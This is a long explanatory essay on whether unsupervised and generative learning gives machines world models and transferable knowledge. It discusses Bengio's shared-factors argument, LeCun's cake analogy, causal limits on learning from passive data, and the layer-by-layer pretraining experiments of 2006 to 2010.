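# Learning a model of the world instead of a task: the case for unsupervised and generative learning

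## What the claim says and the ideas it needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Researchers have long disagreed about which measure to choose. One option is to score the network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or winning a game. Another is to score it on how well it predicts the data themselves, such as the missing part of a picture, the next word of a text, or the next second of a video. Researchers call this second option unsupervised learning. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the data already contain them.

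Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have argued for many years that machines should first learn the structure of their data, without labels or rewards. They claim that a machine that learns this way gains knowledge useful for many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when training began.

### Three claims in one

That sentence runs together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

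The most modest claim, the transfer claim, is that modelling the data gives a network internal features that help on many later tasks. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, based it on the assumption that some of the hidden causes that explain the data also explain much of the answer to a given question about the data, and that the answers to different questions share some of these causes.

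The world-model claim is that a network which models its data well ends up with an internal model of whatever produced the data. For example, a network trained on videos would come to represent objects and motion in addition to patterns of pixels.

The general-ability claim holds that learning the structure of the world is a better route to broadly capable machines than training for particular tasks. Bengio and his co-authors leaned toward this view when they wrote that an AI "must fundamentally understand the world around us". Brown University (2026) reported LeCun's view that the next frontier is systems that create their own abstract models of the world.

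Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A network could learn to detect edges and textures that help on many tasks without learning anything that could fairly be called a model of the world. Training for a task can also produce a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points to navigation agents that learned from reward alone and still developed what look like internal maps. So finding a world model inside an unsupervised network would not, by itself, show that unsupervised learning is the better route.

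### The vocabulary, with a ball and a ramp

Suppose a laboratory films a ball rolling down a ramp 100,000 times, varying the ramp's angle, its surface and the lighting. Each video x has 12 frames of 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 49,152 numbers in total.

A label y is an answer that someone attaches to a video x, such as "the ball stops before the edge of the table". A network that learns only to give the label for a video is a discriminative model. It learns P(y|x), the probability of y given x. A reward is a score for an outcome. For example, a robot that tilts the ramp might get 1 point when the ball drops into a cup and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is training with such scores.

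P(x) is the probability of the video itself. A model of P(x), or generative model, should give a high probability to videos in which the ball speeds up downhill and a very low one to videos in which it vanishes halfway. This may sound remote from prediction, but the two are closely tied. By the rules of probability, a video with frames x₁ to x₁₂ satisfies

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₁, x₂) · … · P(x₁₂|x₁, …, x₁₁),

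so a network that starts with the right probabilities for the first frame, and then gives the right probabilities for each next frame, has a complete model of P(x). Predicting one part of the data from another part in this way is self-supervised learning, the form that most unsupervised learning now takes.

Latent variables are the quantities that produce the pixels the camera records: the angle of the ramp, the position and speed of the ball, the friction of the surface, and the brightness of the lamp. A network's encoder turns its input into a set of internal numbers called a representation, which might have 256 numbers in place of the input's 49,152. According to Bengio and his colleagues, a good representation often captures how probable each value of the latent variables is, given the input, and is also useful as input to a network that predicts labels.

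Pretraining is the general first stage of training, which here uses all 100,000 videos without labels. In fine-tuning, a later stage, the engineers adapt the same network to a particular task, perhaps with a few hundred labelled videos. A downstream task is any task on which they use or test the pretrained representation. To test it with a linear probe, they freeze the encoder and fit only a weighted sum of its outputs, such as "angle ≈ w₁z₁ + … + w₂₅₆z₂₅₆ + b", where the z's are the 256 numbers of the representation. If the sum comes close to the true angle, the representation already contained that information.

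### What counts as a world model

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "world model". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, begins by acknowledging this, and Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, attribute it partly to the separation between research communities. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves an agent's performance. Both can report strong progress on "world models" even though their results can't be compared.

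On the weaker definition, a world model is any internal state that tracks the state of the world. Li and colleagues make this precise. Let w be the full state of the world, which is far too complicated to write down, and let φ(w) be a simplified description of it, such as the position of the ball. Let z be the network's internal numbers. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers the description from those numbers, so that g(z) = φ(w) to a good approximation. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the description itself, even if the network had not. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. They also refuse to infer a world model from good performance, because a lookup table could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe, and they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model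 of the game. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a related definition from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, who describes world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in the world.

The stronger definition adds change and action. In the Brown University article, LeCun describes a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write this as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), meaning that the model uses the state s and action a at time t to predict the next state, the next observation o and the reward r. Robotics researchers tend to use a strict definition. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes systems that only generate plausible future video. In *WorldFoundry*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026)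 also require that an intervention make a lasting change to the model's state that constrains later predictions. For example, if a hand tilts the ramp while the camera points elsewhere, the ball must still roll differently when the camera returns.

A network can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a probe can read the ball's position from an encoder that has no input for actions, the encoder meets only the weaker definition. Li and colleagues note that the simulators other researchers call world models do not necessarily contain one in their sense, since correct predictions do not guarantee that a simple probe can read the state. A network that passes the weaker test *tracks the state* of the world, while a *world model* in the full sense also predicts how that state changes, including under the agent's own actions.

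### Predicting what follows and predicting what an action would do

Actions bring in a difficulty for which the barometer is a standard illustration. As Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, tell it, air pressure and the readout of a barometer rise and fall together, so anyone who sees a high reading should expect high pressure. Now someone pushes the needle up by hand. The pressure stays where it was. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causation, do(X = x) means that an outside action has forced X to take the value x. Then

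P(pressure | barometer = b) ≠ P(pressure), but P(pressure | do(barometer = b)) = P(pressure).

A record of daily readings, however long, contains only the kind of information on the left.

The same problem can arise with the ramp. Suppose half of the ramps have a rough surface that the camera cannot pick up. On a rough ramp the ball rolls 1 metre without a push and 1.5 metres with one; on a smooth ramp it rolls 3 metres or 3.5. A push always adds half a metre. But the person in the videos knows which ramps are rough, and pushes the ball on nine out of ten of those and only one in ten of the smooth ones. In the videos, pushed balls therefore roll 1.7 metres on average and the others 2.8. A network that models these videos perfectly will predict a shorter roll after a push, and a robot that used those predictions to make the ball roll further would choose not to push it. *When Do Causal World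 Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) analyses this pattern in AI agents, where hidden factors influence both the choice of an action and its outcome.

More video of the same kind would not help. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to build two models that agree on everything an observer could see but disagree about what actions do, and it cites a theorem that this gap exists for almost all causal models. Different data would help, such as videos in which a coin toss decides whether to push, and so would further assumptions about what causes what. Giving the network an input for actions is not enough either. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that such an input gives a model the right form for questions about interventions, but concedes that a model trained on passive data can still answer them from spurious correlations. This matters a good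 deal for the world-model claim because most data for unsupervised learning are passive: texts, pictures and videos that people made for their own reasons. These data include some records of experiments and deliberate actions, so a model might still learn from them what actions do, but predicting the data well does not show that it has.

### What the network has to predict

Training methods fall into three families according to their target, and Bengio's and LeCun's own disagreement begins here.

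Some methods, usually called reconstruction, train the network to predict raw data, such as the pixels of the next frame, a missing patch of a picture, or the next word. Language models learn this way in pretraining, and so do most image and video generators. Every pixel counts towards the score, so a flickering lamp that lights up half the frame can take up more of the network's capacity than the ball does.

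In latent prediction, an encoder turns the next frame into a set of numbers, called a representation, and the network predicts this representation from the earlier frames rather than the frame itself. The encoder can therefore leave out the flicker. But it can also give every frame the same representation, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. This failure is known as collapse. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, uses latent prediction.

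When a network is trained on labels or rewards, it needs to keep only the information that helps it predict the label or earn the reward. If the colour of the ball never affects whether it lands in the cup, nothing in the training rewards the network for keeping it.

Working systems often combine learning a model of the world with learning a task. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) first trained a large network to model a game environment without supervision, then trained a much smaller controller to use that model to perform the task. Chatbots learn to predict text before their makers train them for tasks. A good final score for such a system does not show which stage of training was responsible.

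### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct test of the transfer claim is to pretrain one network on the unlabelled videos, use it for several downstream tasks (how steep is the ramp, where will the ball stop, what is the surface) and compare it with networks that learned each task from scratch. If the pretrained network does better, this shows only that its representation holds what those tasks need. The network could excel at all three tasks and contain nothing about weight, because a solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at the same rate whatever its mass, if air resistance is negligible. For a fair test of the general-ability claim, the network trained on tasks should also have similar amounts of data and computation.

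In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use transfer to test whether a network has learned a world model. They fine-tune the network on many small artificial data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state, and look at how it extrapolates. If the network has learned that state, it should give matching answers for two inputs that share a state and usually different answers for inputs that do not. The method measures behaviour, so it can be used even when nobody can interpret the network's internal numbers.

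Label efficiency is the number of labelled examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. If pretraining reduces that number from 10,000 to 100, it saves a lot of human work. The saving may matter little where labels are cheap, though, and an advantage at 100 labels can disappear at a million. Such results therefore support the transfer claim only for the amounts of data tested.

Probing examines a network's internal representation, but its results are easy to overinterpret. If a white ball of fixed size is the only bright thing in the frame, its horizontal position is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so a linear probe can find it in the raw video without a trained network. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function cannot extract it from the input. They suggest a random, untrained encoder as a further check when the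 input and the representation differ greatly in size. Even then, the network may not use the information that the probe finds. To test whether it does, experimenters edit the representation and observe the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the text's sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

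Planning tests whether a model is a world model in the full sense. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the network encodes the current view and the goal, the model predicts where a candidate series of actions would lead, and the planner scores the series by the predicted final state. Success is evidence that the model predicts the effects of actions well enough for those goals. Realistic video is much weaker evidence; Tian and colleagues call visual plausibility neither necessary nor sufficient. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) grades claims by whether the predicted futures are consistent, then whether they respond correctly to interventions, and finally whether the predictions improve decisions. But a planning score depends on the planner as well as the model. A planner that observes the world again after every action can succeed with a model that is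 accurate only one step ahead, and a poor planner can fail even with a good model.

Robustness is how well a model performs under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), which Bengio co-wrote, warns that a purely statistical model is accurate only under identical conditions, and that an intervention can make its predictions arbitrarily wrong. To test robustness with the ball, experimenters might change the lamp or use steeper ramps than any in the training videos. A new lamp should disrupt a network that relies on the look of the laboratory, but not one that relies on angle and speed. The test works only if the conditions are new to the model, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they are when the model has trained on much of the internet.

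## Why Bengio and LeCun expect it to hold, and when it must fail

Bengio and LeCun made their case for unsupervised learning before most of the evidence was available, so they relied on general arguments. Bengio reasoned from where data come from, and LeCun from how much information a learner can get from each example. Both arguments hold only under certain conditions, some of which Bengio and LeCun stated themselves.

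### A few causes behind many tasks

Bengio assumes that a modest number of factors that vary more or less independently produce the data. On the ramp these might be the angle, the friction, the brightness of the lamp and the strength of the push. If each has 10 settings, there are 10,000 combinations. A learner that treats every combination as a separate case needs examples of all 10,000. If it separates the four factors, it has only 40 settings to learn about, provided that what it learns about steep ramps under a bright lamp also holds under a dim one. *Distributed Representations*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, similarly argues that a network can learn to detect glasses in photographs of people without seeing them on every combination of age and sex.

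Each task then depends on some of the factors. Estimating the slope requires only the angle, while predicting where the ball stops requires the angle, the friction and the push. In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues drew tasks as depending on overlapping sets of factors. Because these two tasks share the angle, what a network learns about it for one also helps with the other. A network that has already found the factors in unlabelled videos could learn a new task from a few labels, because it would only have to learn which factors matter and how. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) called separating the factors "almost like pre-solving any possible task" to which the data are relevant.

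Bengio and his co-authors advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical, because engineers often cannot tell beforehand which features will matter, and one representation may have to serve several tasks. Training on labels alone would keep only the factors that affect those labels.

The factors that explain the data may still not be the ones that determine a particular answer. Bengio (2012) therefore argues in *Deep Learning of Representations for Unsupervised and Transfer Learning* that unsupervised learning is useful if P(x) is "structurally related" to the task of interest, such as predicting P(y|x).

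The review gives a reason to expect this to hold often. People may have named the categories they did because things already fall into those groups. Cats, for example, resemble one another much more than they resemble chairs, and very little lies in between. If so, many of the questions people ask are about structure that P(x) contains. This seems plausible for common nouns, but much less so for a question such as whether a photograph is still under copyright, since the pixels may contain no evidence of the answer.

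Bengio and his co-authors also left open whether fitting P(x) well is enough to separate the factors or whether training needs further assumptions. Whether any method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data is a separate mathematical question.

### LeCun's cake

LeCun's argument is based on how much information the machine has to predict. His slides *A Path to AI*, posted in January 2017, sort the kinds of training by that amount and compare them to the parts of a cake.

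| Training | What the machine predicts | LeCun's estimate per sample | One ramp video | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A score, once in a while | A few bits, for some samples | 1 bit (in the cup or not) | Cherry |
| Labels | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits | 1 bit (stops before the edge or not) | Icing |
| Unsupervised | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits | Up to 393,216 bits | Sponge |

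A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among 1,000 equally likely categories carries about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The figure for the ramp video is 49,152 pixels times 8 bits per grey value.

LeCun's premise is that the number of samples a large machine needs depends on how much information it must predict per sample. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who applied the same reasoning to the brain. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so learning would need roughly 10⁵ constraints per second to settle them all. Hinton thought that only the senses supply that much. This assumes that each synapse needs its own piece of evidence. Classical learning theory guarantees good performance on new data when a model fits its training data and has fewer parameters than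 examples, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a network with more parameters than label bits may still learn well.

The slides also contain an argument about common sense, which LeCun defined as the ability to fill in blanks, such as inferring the future from the past, the hidden part of an object from the visible part, or a missing word from its neighbours. One of his examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". Readers use their knowledge of how objects fit into containers, rather than grammar, to tell that "it" is the trophy, and that it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". If LeCun's definition is right, training a machine to predict what is missing is the obvious way to give it common sense.

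In the abstract of his 2016 NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, LeCun wrote that people and animals acquire common sense by observing the world, acting in it and understanding its physical constraints. With most unlabelled data, a machine can only observe.

### The argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different justification in a 2023 talk, transcribed in the blog post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He found it puzzling that training a network to predict data should help with a task that is not part of the training objective, and he explained it through compression. A model that gives an item the probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Let X be the unlabelled data, Y the data for the task, and C the length of a compressed file. For a good compressor, C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),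 because patterns in X can help to shorten Y. If X alone takes 1,000,000 bits, Y alone takes 100, and the two together take 1,000,040, then they share 60 bits of structure. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can do this in general, but Sutskever suggested that training ever larger networks approximates it increasingly well. A learner that compresses well enough is guaranteed low "regret", meaning that it has obtained nearly all the help that X can give, and nobody else could have done much better with the same data. Sutskever acknowledged that X may give no help at all, for example if it is uniformly distributed. He also said that the theory does not explain why a linear probe can so often read the useful information.

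### One label per cluster, and a million inputs that teach nothing

The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes one case in which unlabelled data are almost enough to solve the task and another in which they don't help at all.

Let x be a single number, and let the data come from three groups of equal size. Group A is spread evenly from 0 to 2, group B from 3 to 9, and group C from 10 to 12. Three thousand unlabelled points will show three clusters with gaps between 2 and 3 and between 9 and 10, although they cannot show what the groups are called. One labelled example from each group supplies the names, say A at 1, B at 8 and C at 11, and the learner can then label all further points correctly. (Someone who picks points to label at random needs 5.5 of them on average to get one from each group.)

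Without the unlabelled points, a learner might reasonably give each new point the label of the nearest of the three labelled examples. It would put the border between A and B at 4.5 and mislabel every B between 3 and 4.5, which is a quarter of the Bs, or one point in twelve overall.

For the second case, spread the inputs evenly from 0 to 12, and let the answer be A below some threshold t and B above it. Every input has the density 1/12 wherever the threshold lies, so the probability density of n unlabelled inputs is

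P(x₁, …, xₙ | t) = (1/12)ⁿ,

which does not contain t. A learner that thought t = 3 and t = 8 equally likely beforehand has no reason to change its mind after a million unlabelled inputs. Labels do help here. A hundred random ones typically confine the threshold to a gap about 0.24 wide.

Clusters alone are not enough, either. If the three groups stay the same but the question becomes whether x is greater than 6, the answer changes in the middle of group B, where the data have no gap. A learner that assumes one answer per cluster will apply its label at 8 to all of B and get half the group wrong, or one point in six overall. A learner with only the three labels would still put its border at 4.5 and get only one point in twelve wrong. The unlabelled data made the first learner less accurate because it relied on a relation between P(x) and the answer that did not hold.

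### Which way the causes run

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed a rule for judging in advance whether unlabelled data can help in semi-supervised learning, where a learner gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. They expect that the unlabelled inputs can help when the label y causes the input x, but are useless when x causes y.

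The rule assumes that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. For example, we can't learn anything about gravity or friction from the angles a laboratory chooses for its ramps. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery can stay the same across species even though the sequences differ.

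Suppose first that x causes y. The joint distribution splits into the cause and the mechanism:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x).

The learner has to estimate P(y|x), which is the mechanism. More unlabelled inputs improve its estimate of P(x), but by assumption P(x) contains no information about the mechanism, so they don't help.

Suppose instead that y causes x, as when someone's intention to write a 7 produces the strokes on the page. The independent pieces are now P(y) and P(x|y), and

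P(x) = Σ_y P(x|y) · P(y) and P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x).

The distribution that the learner can observe without labels and the one it wants are made of the same two pieces, so evidence about the first is usually evidence about the second. On the ramps with a hidden rough or smooth surface, for instance, an unpushed ball rolled 1 metre or 3 metres. The learner can tell from the two clumps in a list of distances that there are two kinds of ramp, but it can't learn how far a ball will roll from a list of surfaces alone.

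Sometimes the effects give away the whole mechanism. Let a cause c be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let its effect be e = c². Someone who sees only causes sees a flat distribution, and cannot tell whether the mechanism squares them or cubes them. Someone who sees only effects finds them bunched near zero, with half of them below 0.25. If this observer assumes that causes are evenly spread and that larger causes have larger effects, the rule follows. The share of effects at or below e must equal the cause that produced e, and this share is √e. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives a measure of the information shared in such cases,

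∫ log g′(e) p(e) de − ∫ log g′(e) de,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1, p(e) is the density of the effects, g is the rule that leads back from effect to cause, and g′ is its slope. For squaring, the measure comes to 0.5. The corresponding quantity in the causal direction is zero.

P(x) helps in learning P(y|x) because cause and mechanism are independent. The textbook attributes the link partly to Bayes' rule, the formula for P(y|x) above, but that rule also holds for uniform inputs, where P(x) is no help. Suppose y is A half of the time, with x then spread evenly from 0 to 6, and B the other half, with x spread evenly from 6 to 12. Here y causes x, yet the inputs are uniform overall, so P(x) does not reveal the border at 6. This happens only because the shares of A and B are exactly proportional to the widths of their ranges. If A's share falls to 30 per cent, the density is 0.05 below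 the border and about 0.117 above it, and this step shows where the border is. If P(y) really is set independently of P(x|y), such exact matches should be rare.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the rule using results from three other studies. They judged the causal direction in each data set, then looked at where unlabelled data had helped. The first study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight data sets, with 100 labels in each. Unlabelled data helped on most of the sets in which y caused some of the inputs or shared a hidden cause with them, and made no significant difference on the one set in which x caused y. A single set is very weak evidence, and the semi-supervised methods differed from the ordinary classifiers in more than their use of unlabelled data.

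The second study tested self-training on 26 data sets. In self-training, a classifier labels new inputs and then learns from those labels. This allowed a cleaner comparison, because each classifier could serve as its own baseline. Self-training brought no significant gain on the three sets in which x caused y, but it brought gains on several of the others.

In the third study, Schölkopf and colleagues predicted numbers instead of categories, on 31 data sets. Before analysing the results, they sorted the sets by their own judgement of which variable was the cause. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven sets in which y was the cause (p = 0.0156), and usually changed little on the nine in which x was the cause (p = 0.6523). The first p-value is the smallest this test can produce with seven data sets. The second does not show that unlabelled data were useless, since a test on nine sets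 could easily miss a small gain. They called the analysis preliminary, but all three comparisons point in the same direction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks.

Under this rule, unlabelled data can help with many of the tasks that Bengio and LeCun had in mind. A cat causes the pixels in its photograph. If an annotator looks at the photograph and types "cat", the label is an effect of the photograph, but the cat is a cause of both. Schölkopf and colleagues include such common causes among the cases where unlabelled data may help.

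Unlabelled pictures look less useful for predicting consequences, because the angle of the ramp causes the stopping point. They can still help a network read the angle from an image, since the pixels are effects of the angle, even if they reveal nothing about how the angle affects the stopping point. In self-supervised learning, the answer is often part of the data. A complete video shows where the ball stopped, and a full model of such videos includes the probability of each ending given the beginning. The rule of Schölkopf and colleagues limits only what unlabelled inputs can teach about an answer that the data leave out.

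### A better model of the wrong things

Even when P(x) contains what a task needs, training may use the network's capacity for other things. Bengio conceded in 2013 that many factors that explain only the inputs may dominate those that also explain the answer.

Suppose a curtain hangs behind the ramp and ripples in a draught. It covers 1,000 pixels, and a model that learns how it moves saves 0.4 bits per pixel in each of the 11 frames after the first, or 4,400 bits per video. The ball could be in any of 64 × 64 = 4,096 places, which takes 12 bits to specify. A model that has learned how balls roll might need only 2, saving 10 bits per frame, or 110 bits per video. Learning the curtain therefore improves P(x) by 40 times as many bits as learning the ball, and a network too small to learn both would score better by learning the curtain. One network's P(x) could also be better than another's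 by thousands of bits per video even if both predicted the ball equally well.

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a small representation and then rebuilds the input from it. The textbook describes a robotics task in which an autoencoder rebuilt the scene without the ping-pong ball, although the ball mattered to the task. The same robot could handle baseballs, which cover more of the picture.

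The difference comes from the training score, which was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between true and rebuilt pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, leaving out a ball that covers 4 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5 adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the total squared error. Getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.02, which few people would notice, adds 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 1.6. Models trained with the same score to generate pictures of human heads often left out the ears.

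Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no network can represent every factor behind a scene. They point out that people don't either, since they routinely miss changes unrelated to what they are doing. The textbook offers two main remedies. One is a much larger representation, which has room for the ball as well as the curtain. The other is to use some labels during training so that the network learns which factors matter, but this gives up part of the aim of learning without a task in mind.

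The same objection applies to LeCun's count of bits, and he anticipated it. Next to "millions of bits", he warns on his slides that "these are unreliable bits". A model can learn nothing useful from some of them. If the last two of the 8 bits in each pixel are sensor noise, a quarter of the bits in a ramp video, 98,304 in total, are impossible to predict. A model has to learn only that they are random. The curtain's movement, however, can be learned, and learning it takes up capacity.

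Sutskever's inequality limits how much the remaining bits can help with any one task. The structure that X and Y share is C(X) + C(Y) − C(X, Y). Compressing both files takes at least as many bits as compressing X alone, so the shared structure cannot exceed C(Y). The 100,000 ramp videos contain up to 39 billion bits, but their yes-or-no labels contain at most 100,000 bits in total, one per video. Learning from the videos can therefore save at most 100,000 bits on that task, however well a network models them.

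LeCun can fairly reply that he was never interested in a single label. The ceiling rises with every new task, and a machine with common sense would face many. Even if only one bit in 10,000 were useful, each ramp video would still supply about 39 useful bits, compared with one bit in its label. The count therefore supports the view that raw data can hold far more useful information than labels do. But it gives no reason to think that a network of limited size will learn the useful part when it is scored on predicting everything.

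In 2016 LeCun thought the main technical difficulty was instead that the world is only partly predictable. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a half-bright ball on each side, a picture that never occurs. His remedy at the time was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real futures from predicted ones and the first learns to make predictions that the second classifies as real. Any pattern that the second network can recognise now affects the score, however few pixels it covers. LeCun later argued against predicting pixels at all.

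## Layer-by-layer pretraining of image classifiers, 2006 to 2014

The first large test of the transfer claim began in 2006, when researchers found that they could train deep networks well if they began the training without labels. A deep network has several hidden layers, the layers of units between its input and output. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that before 2006 deep networks had generally performed no better, and often worse, than networks with one or two hidden layers.

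The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight (the strength of one connection) would change the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Engineers drew the starting weights at random. Hinton (2006) explained in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* why this worked badly. If the starting weights are small, the correction signal shrinks at every layer it passes down through, so the lowest layers hardly learn. If they are large, the random draw has already committed the network to one region of possible settings, which may be a poor one. Hinton also argued that labels carry little information, a point LeCun later made with his cake analogy.

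Hinton's remedy, which he put in his title, is for a network to learn to generate the images first and learn their labels afterwards. It relies on the same idea as Bengio's argument about shared factors. Latent variables such as position, size and shape explain pictures of dogs, and some of these variables also predict the label.

### Training one layer at a time

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that LeCun and others prepared. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers.

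Hinton built his networks from restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of pixels and a layer of feature detectors. Every pixel i has a connection to every detector j, with weight wᵢⱼ, and there are no connections within a layer. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Training repeats four steps:

1. Show the machine an image. Detector j turns on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ sᵢwᵢⱼ)), where sᵢ is the state of pixel i and bⱼ is the detector's general tendency to be on.
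2. Use the same weights in the other direction, so that the active detectors determine how likely each pixel is to turn on. The result is a reconstruction of the image.
3. Let the detectors respond to the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩recon), where ε is a small step size and the brackets stand for how often pixel i and detector j are on together.

If a pixel and a detector are on together for 30% of the real images but only 20% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.1 times the learning rate, which makes the pairing more common in later reconstructions. Training uses no labels, and the weights settle when each pairing is as common in the reconstructions as in the real images.

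The engineer then freezes this layer and trains a second machine on its detectors' responses to the training images. A third machine learns from the second in the same way. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, called the resulting stack a deep belief net. They proved that adding a layer can only raise a lower bound on the log probability of the training data, provided that no layer is smaller than the one below it and the new weights start at suitable values. The proof assumes slow, exact training, so the guarantee does not hold for the four-step shortcut above, although the shortcut works well in practice.

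Their own network had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 detectors. It did use labels. Ten label units fed into the top layer, so the network modelled images and labels together. After a few hours of training per layer, it misread 2.49% of the test digits. Further generative training, which brought the total to about a week, reduced this to 1.25%. A support vector machine, the best rival that also had no built-in knowledge of image geometry, misread 1.4%. When the researchers held one label unit on, the network produced pictures of the corresponding digit.

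Hinton then tried the recipe that became standard. He pretrained the same three layers without labels, added an output layer, and fine-tuned the whole network with gentle backpropagation. The error was about 1.12%, against 2.27% for a network of this size that started from random weights. This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, because a network this large was a poor choice for training from random weights. Hinton and colleagues listed a smaller network, trained by backpropagation alone, with an error of 1.51%. The pretrained network made 39 fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits than this smaller one.

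Bengio and colleagues showed that the method did not depend on Boltzmann machines by training each layer as an autoencoder instead. As a control, they also pretrained a network layer by layer on the labels, which allowed a direct comparison between learning the data and learning the task.

| Network | Pretraining | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | Boltzmann machines, no labels | 1.2% |
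| Three hidden layers | Autoencoders, no labels | 1.4% |
| Three hidden layers | Layer by layer, with labels | 2.0% |
| Three hidden layers | None | 2.4% |
| One hidden layer | None | 1.9% |

Training one layer at a time therefore explains only part of the gain, and the unsupervised target also helped. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a layer trained to predict the label directly may discard information that later layers could have used.

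They also tried tasks in which the inputs might be less related to the answer. On a standard data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, pretraining barely changed the mean squared error, which was 4.19 with it and 4.20 without. Pretraining helped more in predicting the next month's return on cotton futures, where it cut the error from 43.0% to 35.8%. Mixing labels into the pretraining cut it further, to 31.4%. These results are consistent with the condition that P(x) must be related to P(y|x) for pretraining to help.

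### Three explanations for the gain

On MNIST, the pretrained networks saw the same images as the others, so extra data cannot explain why they did better. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compared three explanations. Pretraining might simply give the weights a better size. It might make optimisation easier, so that backpropagation reaches a lower training error. Or it might act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting chance details of its training examples but usually raises its training error somewhat.

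Researchers trained networks with one to five hidden layers, using up to 400 random starts for each. Some networks had no pretraining. Others were pretrained with Boltzmann machines or with denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore images with some pixels blanked out. With pretraining, the test error fell steadily from one layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, the error rose beyond two layers and varied much more between starts, and the five-layer networks failed to train.

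To test the first explanation, Erhan and colleagues pretrained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new random weights from those distributions. This preserved the overall spread of weight sizes in each layer but removed any relationship between individual weights.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary random weights | Random weights of pretrained size | Pretrained weights |
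|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% | 1.94% | 1.41% |
| 2 | 1.77% | 1.69% | 1.37% |

In two-layer networks, starting with weights of the right sizes recovered 0.08 of the 0.40 points that pretraining gained, which was not a significant difference. In one-layer networks, it made the results worse. Pretraining's benefit must therefore come mostly from how the weights relate to one another.

The other two explanations can be distinguished by training error. If pretraining helps optimisation, pretrained networks should fit their training examples better. If it regularises, they should fit them no better, or worse, but do better on new digits. Erhan and colleagues tracked training and test error throughout training and found that, at the same training error, pretrained networks had lower test error. Pretrained networks with one hidden layer also reached a lower training error, but deeper ones did not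 necessarily.

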